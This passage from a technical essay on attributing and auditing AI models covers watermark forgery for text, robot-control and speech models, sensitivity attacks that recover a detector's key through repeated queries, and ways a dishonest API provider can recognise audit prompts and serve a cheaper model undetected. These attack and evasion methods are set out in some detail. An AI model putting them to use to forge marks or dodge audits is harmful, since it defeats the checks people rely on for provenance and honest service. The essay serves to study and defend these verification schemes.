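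The detector tests every sentence against all four lists and treats the grammar of the previous sentence only as a hint, so it can still recognise a sentence when someone has edited the one before it. This wouldn't work if the list changed with every token, because one token isn't enough to show which list the software used.

KeyedLex's worst result, 53% to 60%, is better than the worst result of any other scheme in the table, but this ranking treats a 60% forgery rate and a 60% loss of signal as equally bad. That makes sense for someone who worries equally about students hiding their use of AI and enemies trying to frame the company. For attribution, a false match does more harm than a missed one, and a detector that accepts a third to a half of forgeries provides poor evidence. SynthID-Text is much better by that standard.

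The low end of the range may also be too favourable to KeyedLex. In a test on the smaller model, a forger given the four true lists passed only 56% of the time, although the detector recognised 87.5% of genuine texts at a stricter threshold. This suggests that the forger used the lists far from perfectly. The 33% achieved without the lists is more than half of the 56% achieved with them, and a forger who wrote better could probably pass more often with the same information.

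### A watermark for robots

One way to stop the leak is to ensure that no context ever recurs. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) does this for models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The watermark is meant to show that a suspect robot service runs on the owner's model.

These models start each short series of movements from a list of random numbers $z$. For some of them, the owner instead uses

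$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r$$

where $r$ is a list of pseudorandom numbers computed from the key, a label for the current run and the position within it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the mark. Both $z$ and $r$ follow the bell curve with a variance of 1, and so does the mixture. The label changes with every run, so the numbers in $r$ don't repeat. During an audit, the verifier records the label and the movements, estimates the starting numbers that would have produced them, and compares these with $r$. A text detector has no such label, which is why text watermarks have to compute their lists from the words themselves.

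The researchers trained new models to imitate the marked robot, but the mark didn't carry over. The verifier could tell imitators of marked and unmarked robots apart no better than chance. The researchers then built a variant that chose from a small table of fixed biases according to the robot's state. As with text, the imitators learned the mark when its biases recurred, and the verifier ranked a marked case above an unmarked one 74% to 87% of the time.

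Liu, Liu and colleagues tested 1,024 wrong keys and set the threshold so that about one in a thousand would pass. A forger who guesses keys at random would therefore need about 1,000 attempts. A search that tried to improve a key step by step found one that scored well on a single run but failed on others. They conclude that forgery behaves like guessing under these conditions, but say they haven't proved that the key is hard to extract.

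Someone who can run the check privately could easily make a thousand guesses, trying random keys on a competitor's robot until one passed, and then claim the robot as their own. A stricter threshold would help. A curve fitted to the results suggests that the owner could set it so that a random key would pass only once in a million or even a billion guesses, and the true key would still pass. But a test of 1,024 keys is too small to confirm a rate of one in a billion. Requiring owners to publish a dated commitment to their key, as Adi and colleagues do for fingerprints, would be more reliable.

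### KeyBound and the single recording

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KeyBound*, make an even narrower claim for a speech watermark, which covers an adversary who has only one marked recording. Their software combines a 16-bit message with a 16-bit secret mask by XOR, and a neural network hides the result in the sound. Anyone can detect that a recording carries a mark, but only someone with the mask can read the message. The verifier attributes the recording to a speaker or company if at least 14 of the 16 bits match its registered message. A decoder with the wrong mask produces random bits, which pass with a probability of

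$$\frac{1 + 16 + 120}{2^{16}} = \frac{137}{65{,}536} \approx 0.21\%$$

The numerator counts the ways to get none, one or two bits wrong.

This holds for a single recording because one masked message is consistent with every possible mask. But the system reuses the mask, so somebody who knows the message behind one recording can XOR it with the hidden bits to recover the mask, then unmask the message in every other recording. For example, if the message is 1011 and the hidden bits are 1101, the mask is 0110. Zhu and colleagues state that their claim doesn't cover this case.

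They also tried to move a mark from one recording to another. The neural network adapts the mark to the sound of each recording, and only 4% of copied marks passed, compared with 59% for AudioSeal, an earlier system. Without the adaptation, every copied mark passed. But a more capable forger could read the hidden bits from a genuine recording and use the public network to embed them in a new one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this attack needs no key. To prevent it, they suggest a message authentication code (MAC) or a signature that covers both the message and a fingerprint of the recording, but they leave this to future work.

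### Copying the mark without the key

The forger who re-embeds those bits never learns the mask, and nearly all successful forgeries of text watermarks also work without recovering the key. A green-list watermark can use a 128-bit key and a strong pseudorandom function, so that nobody could compute the key from its outputs, but a forger can still learn from those outputs that "large" tends to follow "very". The key's length is therefore a poor guide to how easily the watermark can be forged.

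Anyone who recovers the key can forge, so a scheme that resists forgery must also resist key recovery. But resisting key recovery doesn't guarantee resistance to forgery, as the imitations of SUMMARK's summaries and the sign-flipping forgery of the ellipse showed.

A forger's knowledge doesn't have to be accurate either. In the usual green-list test with half the vocabulary green, a text of 200 tokens passes with 129 green ones. Suppose the forger has a useful guess at only half of the positions, and is right about 80% of those. The other positions are green half of the time by chance. The text will then contain about

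$$100 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.5 = 130$$

green tokens, which is enough. The detector tolerates this many mistakes because it also has to recognise genuine texts in which the model had little choice of words or a user made some edits.

Settling the dispute therefore requires showing that an imitator cannot produce a new text that passes. A proof that the key is safe, or an experiment in which attackers fail to find it, would not be enough. Signature schemes such as the one by Lin and colleagues come with a proof that new texts cannot be forged under stated assumptions, but for the watermarks that companies use, someone has to test this experimentally.

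### How to test a deployed watermark

Each published experiment covers part of a suitable test, but none has combined the parts on a deployed system. A company could run its real model with a new key for the test, give outside teams the full design, and let them prompt the model without restriction. The teams would write texts on assigned subjects, including some that the model refuses to discuss. To exclude lightly edited copies, the company would check that these texts differed substantially from everything the model had written for the teams. It would then run its normal detector on them.

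The teams should attack with different numbers of marked answers, from perhaps a thousand to ten million. At the prices Jovanović and colleagues paid, ten million answers would cost about $14,000, which anyone with a serious reason to frame a company could afford. Some teams should choose prompts that make the same contexts recur, because that is the obvious way to attack a long context.

Two comparisons used by Carmona and colleagues would make the results much easier to interpret. In the first, the forger favours a random list instead of the learned one, which shows how often strongly biased text passes by accident. On one model, 43% of such texts passed the test for a fixed green list, so a forger with a 50% success rate there would have learned very little. In the second, the forger receives the true lists. If even that forger often fails, the attack uses correct lists poorly, and a low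 success rate is weak evidence about the watermark.

An experiment also needs more forgeries when the detector's false-positive rate is low. If the detector wrongly accepts one text in a thousand, 10,000 worthless forgeries would produce about 10 acceptances, give or take 3. A team that got 20 would probably have learned something about the mark, even though only one in 500 of its texts passed. A typical experiment uses a few hundred forgeries, which is too few to reveal such an effect.

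If success stayed at the level of the random lists up to ten million answers, critics would have little reason to expect ordinary forgers to learn the mark. If it began to rise at, say, 200,000, the company would know roughly when to change its key. Aremu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to choose the number of answers after which to change the key, and that the detector must keep checking every retired key, which raises the false-positive rate unless the company makes the test stricter. Outside researchers can already run the experiment on Google's published code with their own keys. To test Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, they would need the companies' cooperation, but the companies could discard the test key afterwards and publish the results without exposing the key in use.

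## Can an imitator learn the key from the verifier's answers?

A forger who has only marked outputs must guess which features carry the mark, but one who also has access to the detector can test each guess. In the late 1990s, Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described an attack of this kind on image watermarks, called the sensitivity attack. The attacker finds an image that the detector only just accepts, changes it slightly, and checks whether the detector still accepts it.

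### The sensitivity attack

Suppose an image consists of 1,000 numbers. The detector multiplies each by a secret weight between −1 and 1, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. The weights are the key. An attacker who has one marked image can find them in four steps:

1. *Find the threshold.* The detector accepts the marked image and rejects a blank one, so the answer must change somewhere between them. The attacker tries a blend halfway, then keeps halving the range. After about 20 questions, the blend is almost exactly at the threshold.
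2. *Find the sign of one weight.* The attacker adds one unit to a single number in the blend. The detector answers yes if the weight is positive and no if it is negative.
3. *Find its size.* The attacker adds the unit again and takes away half a unit at a reference position, whose weight we can call 1 because only the proportions matter. If the unknown weight is 0.3, the total changes by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the answer is no, so the weight is below 0.5. Taking away a quarter of a unit instead gives a yes, so the weight is above 0.25.
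4. *Repeat for the other weights.*

Ten questions determine a weight to within about 0.002, which is ten binary digits including the sign, so the whole key takes about 10,000 questions. The attacker can then shift the numbers in any unmarked image in the direction of the estimated weights until the detector accepts it. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) points out that someone who has estimated a mark can remove it perfectly and forge it onto other data.

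A forger can manage with just the signs of the weights, which take only 1,000 questions to learn. If the weights follow a bell curve, moving every number by the same amount in the direction of the sign of its weight has about 80% of the effect of an equally large change based on the exact weights.

Modern image detectors are usually neural networks, but for small changes to one image they often behave much like a single sum, with weights that differ from image to image. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) tests how well watermarks with such detectors withstand removal, using an attack that it calls the most efficient for detectors that are roughly linear near the threshold. A forger could instead start from a genuine marked image and move it towards an unmarked photograph, keeping only the steps that the detector still accepts.

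### Near misses and pseudorandom functions

The sensitivity attack works because each small change moves the detector's total a little. A message authentication code (MAC) built on a pseudorandom function doesn't have this weakness. Changing one bit of the message changes the correct tag unpredictably, and the verifier rejects a tag with 127 of its 128 bits right just as it rejects one that is completely wrong. The forger already knows that almost any guess will be rejected, and so learns almost nothing from a rejection.

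Green-list watermarks also use a pseudorandom function, but their detector counts green tokens, and that count changes slightly with each edit. A forger could take a marked text that barely passes, add some words, and work out from the detector's answer whether the last one is green.

The verifier's answers don't reveal the key, but a forger can imitate the mark without it. Even with a four-token context, forging a 200-token text would take several hundred questions to the detector, if the forger tries about two words at each position and asks one or two questions about each word. Carmona and colleagues measured the protection from long contexts against forgers who learned only from marked text, so a public detector could undo much of that protection.

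### How much an answer reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. The 1,000 weights, at ten binary digits each, contain 10,000 bits, so no attack could reliably find them all to that precision with fewer than 10,000 answers. The sensitivity attack therefore needs about as few answers as any attack could.

By the same count, 128 answers could be enough to determine a 128-bit key. Each question would have to divide the remaining keys into two equal halves, one that answers yes and one that answers no. Most questions are less informative. If the answer is yes with probability $p$, it carries on average

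$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when $p$ is one half, but only about 0.011 when $p$ is one in a thousand. Someone who submitted unrelated texts to a detector with that false-positive rate would need more than 11,000 answers to get 128 bits. Near the threshold, yes and no are about equally likely, which is why attackers work there.

A popular detector gives out far more than 128 answers, so its owner can't rely on the attacker having too little information. The key is safe only if finding it takes more computation than the attacker can do. To choose the best questions by brute force, the attacker would have to compute the answers that each of the $2^{128}$ possible keys would produce. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take about ten trillion years, and nobody knows a much faster way for a good pseudorandom function. The detector with 1,000 weights is easier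 to attack because the attacker only has to halve a range repeatedly.

### Proofs that cover only one attempt

The usual proof of a low false-positive rate covers only texts chosen independently of the key. If each such text has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, a list of 1,000 has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of including one that passes.

An attacker who adapts to the answers does no better than this until the first yes, because as long as every answer is no, the attacker could have written the whole list of questions in advance. After a yes, the next question depends on the key and the calculation no longer applies. A forger who has a genuine marked output can get that first yes immediately.

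Proofs about removal can have the same gap. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach give an example suggested by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. It is a good watermark with an added rule that the model leaves its answer unmarked whenever the prompt carries the mark. An attacker can't exploit this rule with a single prompt, because writing a marked prompt requires the key, but with two prompts they can paste the first answer into the second and get an unmarked reply. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach had claimed that, for certain watermarks, protection against one prompt implies protection against many, until Christ and Gunn pointed out the error.

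The corrected paper defines robustness for users who send as many prompts as they like and combine the answers. The detector must find the mark whenever the final text contains enough blocks of the model's output, where a block is a stretch with enough randomness to hold the mark. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach prove that the undetectable watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir meets this definition if the user copies a block exactly.

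They also build a watermark that identifies individual users. If several users combine their answers and enough blocks survive, the detector identifies at least one of them and nobody else, except with negligible probability. But these definitions give the attacker access only to the generator, so they don't cover a public detector.

### A detector whose answers are predictable

Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, consider an attacker who can query both the generator and the detector. They start by imagining a system that has no key. It answers two kinds of request:

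- When someone asks it to encode a message, it returns a new random string, and stores the string and the message.
- When someone asks it to decode a string, it compares the string with those in its memory. If the string differs from a stored one in no more than a set share of positions, the system returns the stored message. Otherwise, it rejects the string.

An attacker learns nothing from this system's answers, because they can predict practically all of them by counting the differences from the strings it gave them. Alrabiah and colleagues call a real code ideal if no efficient attacker can tell it from the imaginary system, however they choose their queries. An ideal code's answers can't help an attacker find the key, since the imaginary system doesn't have one. An ideal code also prevents forgery, because it rejects any string that is far from all the strings the attacker has received.

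The pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn don't meet this standard by themselves, partly because they tolerate too many errors. Suppose a code is guaranteed to accept up to 200 changes in a string of 1,000 bits. The decoder may also accept some strings with 230 changes, depending on how the changes fall on its secret sets of positions. An attacker could compare the strings that pass with those that fail and learn about the sets, much as in the sensitivity attack.

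Alrabiah and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom function. The encoder adds a random seed to the message and applies the function to both to compute all its other random choices. Once the decoder has recovered the seed and message, it can rebuild the original string and count the changes exactly, so a string with 200 changes always passes and one with 201 always fails. The encoder also includes an authentication tag, which stops an attacker from forging a valid string for a new message.

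The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for an attacker whose running time grows like $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. It covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions, and it requires that fewer than a quarter of the bits change. No code that carries a message can exceed this limit, because two strings with different messages agree in about half of their positions. An attacker can therefore build a third string that differs from each in about a quarter of its positions, and the decoder can't return both messages.

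The proof also doesn't establish how long a string must be in practice. A code with 10,000 positions and secret sets of five has about $8 \times 10^{17}$ possible sets, which a well-funded attacker could probably search through. Larger sets would be harder to find, but errors would hide their pattern more quickly.

The result is difficult to apply to language models. Song and Shahabi show that ideal codes provide a faithful watermark for a model that chooses every bit by a coin toss, but real text is much more predictable. According to Alrabiah and colleagues, language models typically have only about one bit of randomness per word. Suppose a model can choose half of the bits freely and has no choice about the rest. The free bits can copy the code, but the others match it only half the time, by chance. A quarter of the bits are then wrong, which already reaches the limit before anyone edits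 the text.

Images are more suitable because many image models start from a long list of random numbers that can carry the code almost directly. Alrabiah and colleagues say their results strengthen the guarantees of an existing image watermark of this type. For text, Lin and colleagues also prove that their secret-key watermark resists forgers who can query the detector. However, the watermarks that companies have described publicly don't use either construction, so these proofs don't show that a system like SynthID is safe to open to the public.

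### Google's public detector

In October 2026, Google made its SynthID Detector available worldwide (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or audio file and check it for Google's watermark. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the portal also recognises SynthID marks in files from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and that support for Apple is due to follow. The portal therefore lets anyone query a verifier for several companies' marks at once.

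The portal doesn't accept text. Google said on its developer forum that the public has no tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. The open-source text detector works only for people who run a model and choose the key themselves.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, for an image, the portal reports only whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also flags the segments that carry one, which could give an attacker many answers per upload. If the detector judged each ten-second segment separately, an attacker could join 30 test clips into a five-minute recording and get 30 answers from one upload.

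Google limits daily checks and bans bulk checking by software. Its Gemini app, which offers the same kind of check, has a quota of about ten images a day, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. The portal's limit may differ, but ten a day is a useful figure for estimating how long an attack would take.

An attack on a different image watermark shows how many queries an attacker might need against a harder target. Lee and Chang studied a research scheme for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026). The scheme hides a mark in the 16,384 random numbers the model starts an image from. It then applies a secret rotation to the numbers so that an attacker can't tell which changes would push the image across the detector's threshold.

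Lee and Chang repeatedly added random noise to a marked sample and kept only the noise that stopped the detector from finding the mark. They then used a statistical method called independent component analysis to find the directions that this noise favoured. The attack used about 268 million (16,384²) queries and took around 23 hours on five graphics chips. It recovered every direction of the rotation with an alignment above 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. This makes marks easier to remove, but Lee and Chang did not use the attack to forge marks and did not test it on SynthID.

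The table shows how long each attack would take at ten questions per account per day.

| Attack | Questions | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of 1,000 weights | 1,000 | 100 days | 1 day or less |
| Ten digits of 1,000 weights | 10,000 | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| Secret rotation (Lee and Chang) | 268 million | 73,500 years | 74 years |

The number of questions an attacker would need to ask SynthID depends on its image detector, whose parameters Google keeps private. The daily limit should stop a casual attacker, but if the detector is simple, the limit mostly just forces the attacker to open more accounts. The sensitivity attack bases its questions on earlier answers, but this wouldn't slow it much, because once the attacker has found the threshold, they can measure all 1,000 weights at the same time, in ten rounds of questions. In Lee and Chang's attack, no question depends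 on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send the questions from any number of accounts at once.

Query limits also don't stop an attacker who has a copy of the detector. Lee and Chang mention reverse-SynthID, a popular open-source project that tries to reproduce Google's detector. If the copy is accurate enough, an attacker could query it without limit and use the portal only to check the result.

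### What the defences cost honest users

The detector's owner can give coarse answers, limit queries, look for suspicious patterns, or add noise. Each of these makes an attack harder but makes the detector less useful.

*Coarse answers.* If the detector with 1,000 weights reported its exact total, an attacker could learn each weight with one question instead of ten. Hiding the total therefore adds only modest protection, since the attack still needs only about ten times as many questions. It also keeps a journalist from seeing whether a file passed easily or barely. Google's open-source text detector can also answer "uncertain", which gives users some of this information back but gives the attacker a second threshold to work with.

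Query limits work best against attacks that need millions of questions. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes an attack that needs far fewer, in which somebody removes the watermark from a code file by changing one place at a time and checking after each change. A typical file has 10 to 30 places to change, so an attacker limited to ten checks a day could still finish within a few days. According to the paper, hiding the key behind a zero-knowledge proof doesn't help, because the attacker needs only the final yes or no. It proposes letting only the provider run the detector. A limit strict enough to stop such an attack would also be a serious problem for a newsroom with hundreds of pictures to check after an earthquake.

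*Accounts and pattern detection.* Requiring a phone number or a payment would make 1,000 accounts much more expensive, but it would exclude some honest users and reduce the privacy of the rest. The owner can also look for long series of almost identical files, which the sensitivity attack produces. According to Rijo, Google's portal keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, and such a record could help recognise repeats. But when a picture goes viral, thousands of people may check slightly different crops and compressed copies of it, which could look like an attack. Lee and Chang's noisy samples might also be harder to spot if spread across many accounts and a long period.

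The owner could add noise to the detector's answers, so that it is sometimes wrong when a file is close to the threshold. If it were right 60% of the time there, an attacker could ask about 100 times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 98% of the time. An attack that needed 10,000 questions would then need a million. The owner could compute the noise from the file and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same file always gave the same answer, but the attacker could get around this by changing an unimportant pixel each time. Most honest users would hardly notice the noise, because their files would be far from the threshold. The exceptions would be people with heavily compressed or edited files, for whom the detector is already least reliable.

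If the owner combines coarse answers, noise and a limit of ten checks a day per account, the attack on 1,000 weights would take 1,000 accounts about 100 days. That would probably deter someone who wanted to fake a single picture, but not a government that wanted to forge the mark for years.

A better design can make a much bigger difference. Lee and Chang also built a watermark that uses a new rotation for each image, and their attack recovered nothing useful from it. They prove that an efficient attacker who sends all the questions in one batch can't remove the mark more reliably than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. Marking an image took about a tenth of a second, and generating it took 2.5 seconds. They have no proof against an attacker who chooses questions based on earlier answers, and they outline how one might succeed, so they still recommend query limits.

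## Can the party under test recognise the test?

The owner of a watermark detector can limit who queries it, but a verifier that relies on secret questions has to send them to the party under test. The verifier must therefore hide which requests are tests.

### The arithmetic of a hidden test

Suppose a provider answers a share $\rho$ of its traffic with a cheaper model, recognises a share $s$ of the test questions, and always answers those with the genuine model. The chance that at least one of $n$ questions gets a substituted reply is

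$$1 - \bigl(1 - \rho(1-s)\bigr)^n$$

If the provider substitutes 10% of its traffic and recognises none of the auditor's 50 questions, the chance that at least one gets a substituted reply is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. If it recognises nine in ten, each question has only a 1% chance of getting a substituted reply, and the chance across all 50 falls to about 39%. The auditor would then need about 525 questions to get back to 99.5%. If the provider recognises every question, no number of questions is enough.

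An auditor may receive a substituted reply without detecting it, because the cheaper model will often write something that the genuine model could have written. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which presents an audit called IRIS, calls a reply that is unusual for the advertised model a "tell". Suppose that the substitute answers 10% of unrecognised questions and that 40% of its replies are tells. Each unrecognised question then has a 4% chance of producing a tell from the substitute, and the chance of seeing at least one in 50 such questions is $1 - 0.96^{50}$, or 87%.

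The genuine model also gives unusual replies sometimes. If 5% of its replies are tells, 50 honest replies will contain two or three on average. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate below 5% must therefore see at least six tells in 50 replies before flagging the provider. The tell rates assumed here for the genuine model and the substitute are close to what IRIS measured for one small model and a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The table shows how often this rule would catch a provider that uses the substitute for 10% of its traffic.

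| Questions the provider recognises | Chance of getting a substituted reply | Chance of flagging the provider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 25% |
| Half | 92% | 12% |
| Nine in ten | 39% | 5% |
| All | 0% | 4% |

The last row is the false-positive rate, so a provider that recognises nine questions in ten is hardly more likely to be flagged than an honest one. Asking 500 questions instead of 50 would raise the first figure in the right-hand column from 25% to over 90%, but would raise the third only from 5% to about 9%.

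Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove a general version of this. If the genuine model practically never produces a tell, the number of questions the auditor needs grows like $1/\rho$. If tells from the two models overlap a lot, it grows like $1/\rho^2$. A provider that recognises nine questions in ten cuts the effective $\rho$ to a tenth of its value, so the auditor needs ten times as many questions in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

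### Four ways to get past an auditor

Cai and colleagues describe four strategies for a dishonest provider:

- *Substitute something very similar.* The provider serves a copy of the advertised model with rounded weights, whose answers may differ too little for a test to notice.
- *Substitute at random.* It uses the cheaper model for only some requests, and may lower that share when it sees signs of an audit, such as repeated prompts.
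- *Recognise the questions.* It compares each prompt with known benchmarks and with questions like "What model are you?", looking for exact matches or for similar meaning. It sends any match to the genuine model or returns a stored answer.
- *Reveal less.* It stops returning logprobs or removes other features that auditors use.

The first strategy works even if the party under test cannot recognise the test. Cai and colleagues took four open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters and made two 8-bit copies of each. They trained four kinds of text classifier to tell the copies from the originals, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same approach had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time.

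Benchmarks weren't much better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the copy did slightly better than the original. A provider that doesn't publish its settings could also blame a suspiciously low score on an unusual temperature. Asking a model to identify itself usually reveals its family and developer, but the answers were correct about size or rounding less than 5% of the time. A system prompt identifying the model as Llama often changed even the name it gave.

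Random substitution weakens the tests that do work. The maximum mean discrepancy test lost all its power to detect a rounded copy when the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. With smaller models, the test had less than a 20% chance of detecting a rounded copy even when the copy answered every request. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no purely software-based audit was reliable against a determined provider.

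### Asking for random numbers

Later audits respond to these strategies in different ways. Bruckner asks models, in four languages, for things like a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city. Models are very bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own bias. When asked for the number 30 times in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

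The false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 7.3% when the test used all 40 combinations of task and language, and about 23% when it used only one. The census of 165 models cost $34, so an auditor could afford to repeat the test often.

Bruckner considers three kinds of dishonest provider. The test is well suited to catching the first, which doesn't inspect its traffic. The second looks for known test prompts. He argues that it would struggle to spot them because people can word a request for a random colour in endless ways, and an auditor can mix such requests with ordinary traffic. But he does not test whether rewording a question changes the answers, leaving that to future work.

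The repetition is also a weakness. The auditor has to ask the same question about 15 times to estimate how often each answer comes up, and Cai and colleagues expect a provider to look for repeated prompts, among other signs. Serving software already detects repeated prompt openings so that it can reuse earlier work on them and save computation. In Bruckner's census, 13.4% of requests hit a prompt cache of this kind.

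The third kind of provider trains its cheap model to imitate the expensive one's answers. It has to imitate them only on the kinds of question that auditors ask, so it could pass even if Bruckner is right, as seems plausible, that imitating them on arbitrary everyday questions would amount to running the expensive model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

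### IRIS

IRIS also relies on models being bad at randomness, but asks for short strings of random digits or bits. A classifier examines 179 features of each reply, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of identical symbols are. Before contacting the suspect, the auditor tries the questions on the genuine model and on likely substitutes to find out which question separates them best and how many times to ask it.

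Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models. For each pair of models, they mixed real replies from both to simulate a provider that answers some queries with a different model. With 80 queries and 30% of replies coming from the substitute, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. It also estimated the share of substituted replies to within about four percentage points. When the auditor hadn't studied the substitute model beforehand, the detection rate fell only to 78%.

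These averages cover 218 of the 272 pairs. The models in each of the other 54 pairs were too similar to test reliably, and many were close relatives, such as two models from the Qwen3 family. A provider that wanted to avoid notice would probably choose a close relative.

Detection also depends on how a provider mixes its models. Many services keep a user's session on one machine, so substituted replies can arrive in long runs. In a simulation with one pair of models and a 30% substitution rate, IRIS detected the substitution every time if each request was substituted independently, but only 77% of the time if substitutions came in runs averaging 16 requests.

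IRIS did detect some rounded copies. When Qwen models were rounded to 4 bits, 35% of the replies were tells for the model with 600 million parameters and 100% for the one with 4 billion. Random strings may therefore show differences that are invisible in ordinary prose. The comparison with Cai and colleagues isn't direct, though, because their classifiers had to recognise 8-bit copies, which are closer to the originals.

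### Disguising the request

Few customers repeatedly ask an API for 16 random bits, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin acknowledge that their questions are conspicuous. To test how easily a provider could filter them, they trained a simple classifier on the wording of obvious requests for random output. It caught all 13 of those and three of four disguised versions, such as a request to assign items to bucket A or bucket B. It missed the fourth, a request for a "protocol nonce".

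Another filter looked at the reply instead of the prompt and flagged any bare string of zeros and ones. It caught most of the disguised questions as well, but none when the auditor asked for the bits inside a line of a made-up device log. With eight such replies, the auditor could still distinguish all five commercial models in this test.

So each simple filter misses some disguises, and an auditor can keep inventing new ones. But each new disguise changes the answers somewhat. A classifier trained on the plain question identified the right model only 40% to 74% of the time when it judged eight disguised replies, so the auditor has to collect new reference answers for each version.

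Zhang, Zhang and Qin say the main open threat is a provider that can recognise any request for randomness, whatever its wording. Such a filter doesn't seem difficult to build in 2026. A provider already runs language models, and could have a small one read all prompts and flag those that ask for something random. That would cost far less than answering most requests with an expensive model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest asking the model to begin its answer to a real task with a few random digits, but the same small model could look for that instruction.

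### Auditing with ordinary requests

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, avoids the problem by using requests that real users might send. Its prompts came from recorded chatbot conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, in English and Chinese. The auditor sends each prompt once and scores the reply with the advertised model's weights. Nothing in the wording marks the request as a test, so a provider that wanted to answer all such requests honestly would have to answer most of its customers honestly too.

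An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and, in most settings, usually detected a provider that substituted 10% of its traffic.

Here too, detecting the substituted replies is harder than getting them. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. The auditor flags the endpoint when at least six to nine replies, depending on the setting, are extremely improbable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was so different from the two advertised models that the test usually caught it even at 5% substitution. But when Qwen3.8-27B was replaced by its predecessor, results depended on where the predecessor ran. On long replies from the developer's own platform, the test caught the predecessor at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

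Doubling the number of requests helped in most other cases. For the same predecessor served by another company, power on short replies rose from 33% to 62%.

The method also deliberately treats copies of the model rounded to 8 or 4 bits as legitimate, because some honest providers serve them. As a result, it flagged Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of audits. A customer who paid for the full-precision model would need a different test to detect this substitution.

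A provider might still recognise the prompts if the auditor takes them from a public collection, as *API-TAIL* did with its chatbot conversations. The auditor can easily replace them, because scoring a reply to a new prompt doesn't require collecting reference answers first. The provider might also recognise the auditor's account and treat that customer honestly, so an audit is more convincing if the prompts are sent from many ordinary accounts.

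The same scoring could allow an audit without test questions. A customer could keep the replies from its own work and score them afterwards, so the provider would have no test to recognise. *API-TAIL* doesn't try this, and the customer would have to recalibrate the threshold on prompts like its own. SUMMARK has a similar advantage because its auditor can check every marked summary, but it depends on the provider's cooperation. For closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have, auditors still have to rely on questions that are easier to recognise.

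### Evidence from resellers

Providers that could evade an audit may not try to. The study of "shadow APIs" by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, first posted in March 2026, gives some idea of what real resellers do. The researchers didn't contact the resellers during the audit because this might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed LLMmap, a published test that names the known model whose answers are most similar to the endpoint's. For another three, LLMmap named the right model but the match was poor. On a small test set with known models, it wrongly failed honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average.

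LLMmap's questions were public, so a careful reseller could have recognised them. Many endpoints still failed, which suggests that most of these resellers weren't looking for them. A pass is harder to interpret, since the reseller could be honest or could have recognised the test.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call an endpoint inconsistent if its scores or answers differ from the official ones. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a reseller sells an endpoint under one model's name and its fingerprint matches a different model. Even then, they don't claim to know what the reseller intended.

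Their results for Gemini-2.5-flash show why this caution is necessary. The model's score on medical exam questions collapsed at all three resellers tested, yet its fingerprint was correct at each. The researchers suspect that the resellers called the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. If so, customers got much worse answers from the model they had paid for.

At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below the official version's. A model that small is very unlikely to come so close. LLMmap can only identify models in its database, so it may have misidentified the substitute. Or the resellers may have sent well-known benchmark questions to GPT-5 and other requests to a cheaper model, as in the third strategy that Cai and colleagues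 describe. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

Endpoints also often differ where nobody suspects a swap. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served an open model under the same name, including two providers both advertising 8-bit weights. Bruckner compared 34 such pairs and found that ten were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He treats these differences as statistical findings, not accusations of fraud, because updated weights or openly permitted rounding could explain them.

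Since the study, some resellers have put "model verification passed" badges on their price lists, and websites now offer automatic tests of an endpoint. This may deter careless cheating, but a popular testing site also gives resellers a set of questions to recognise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend testing throughout a research project by mixing questions into the normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests.

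### Models in the hands of a thief

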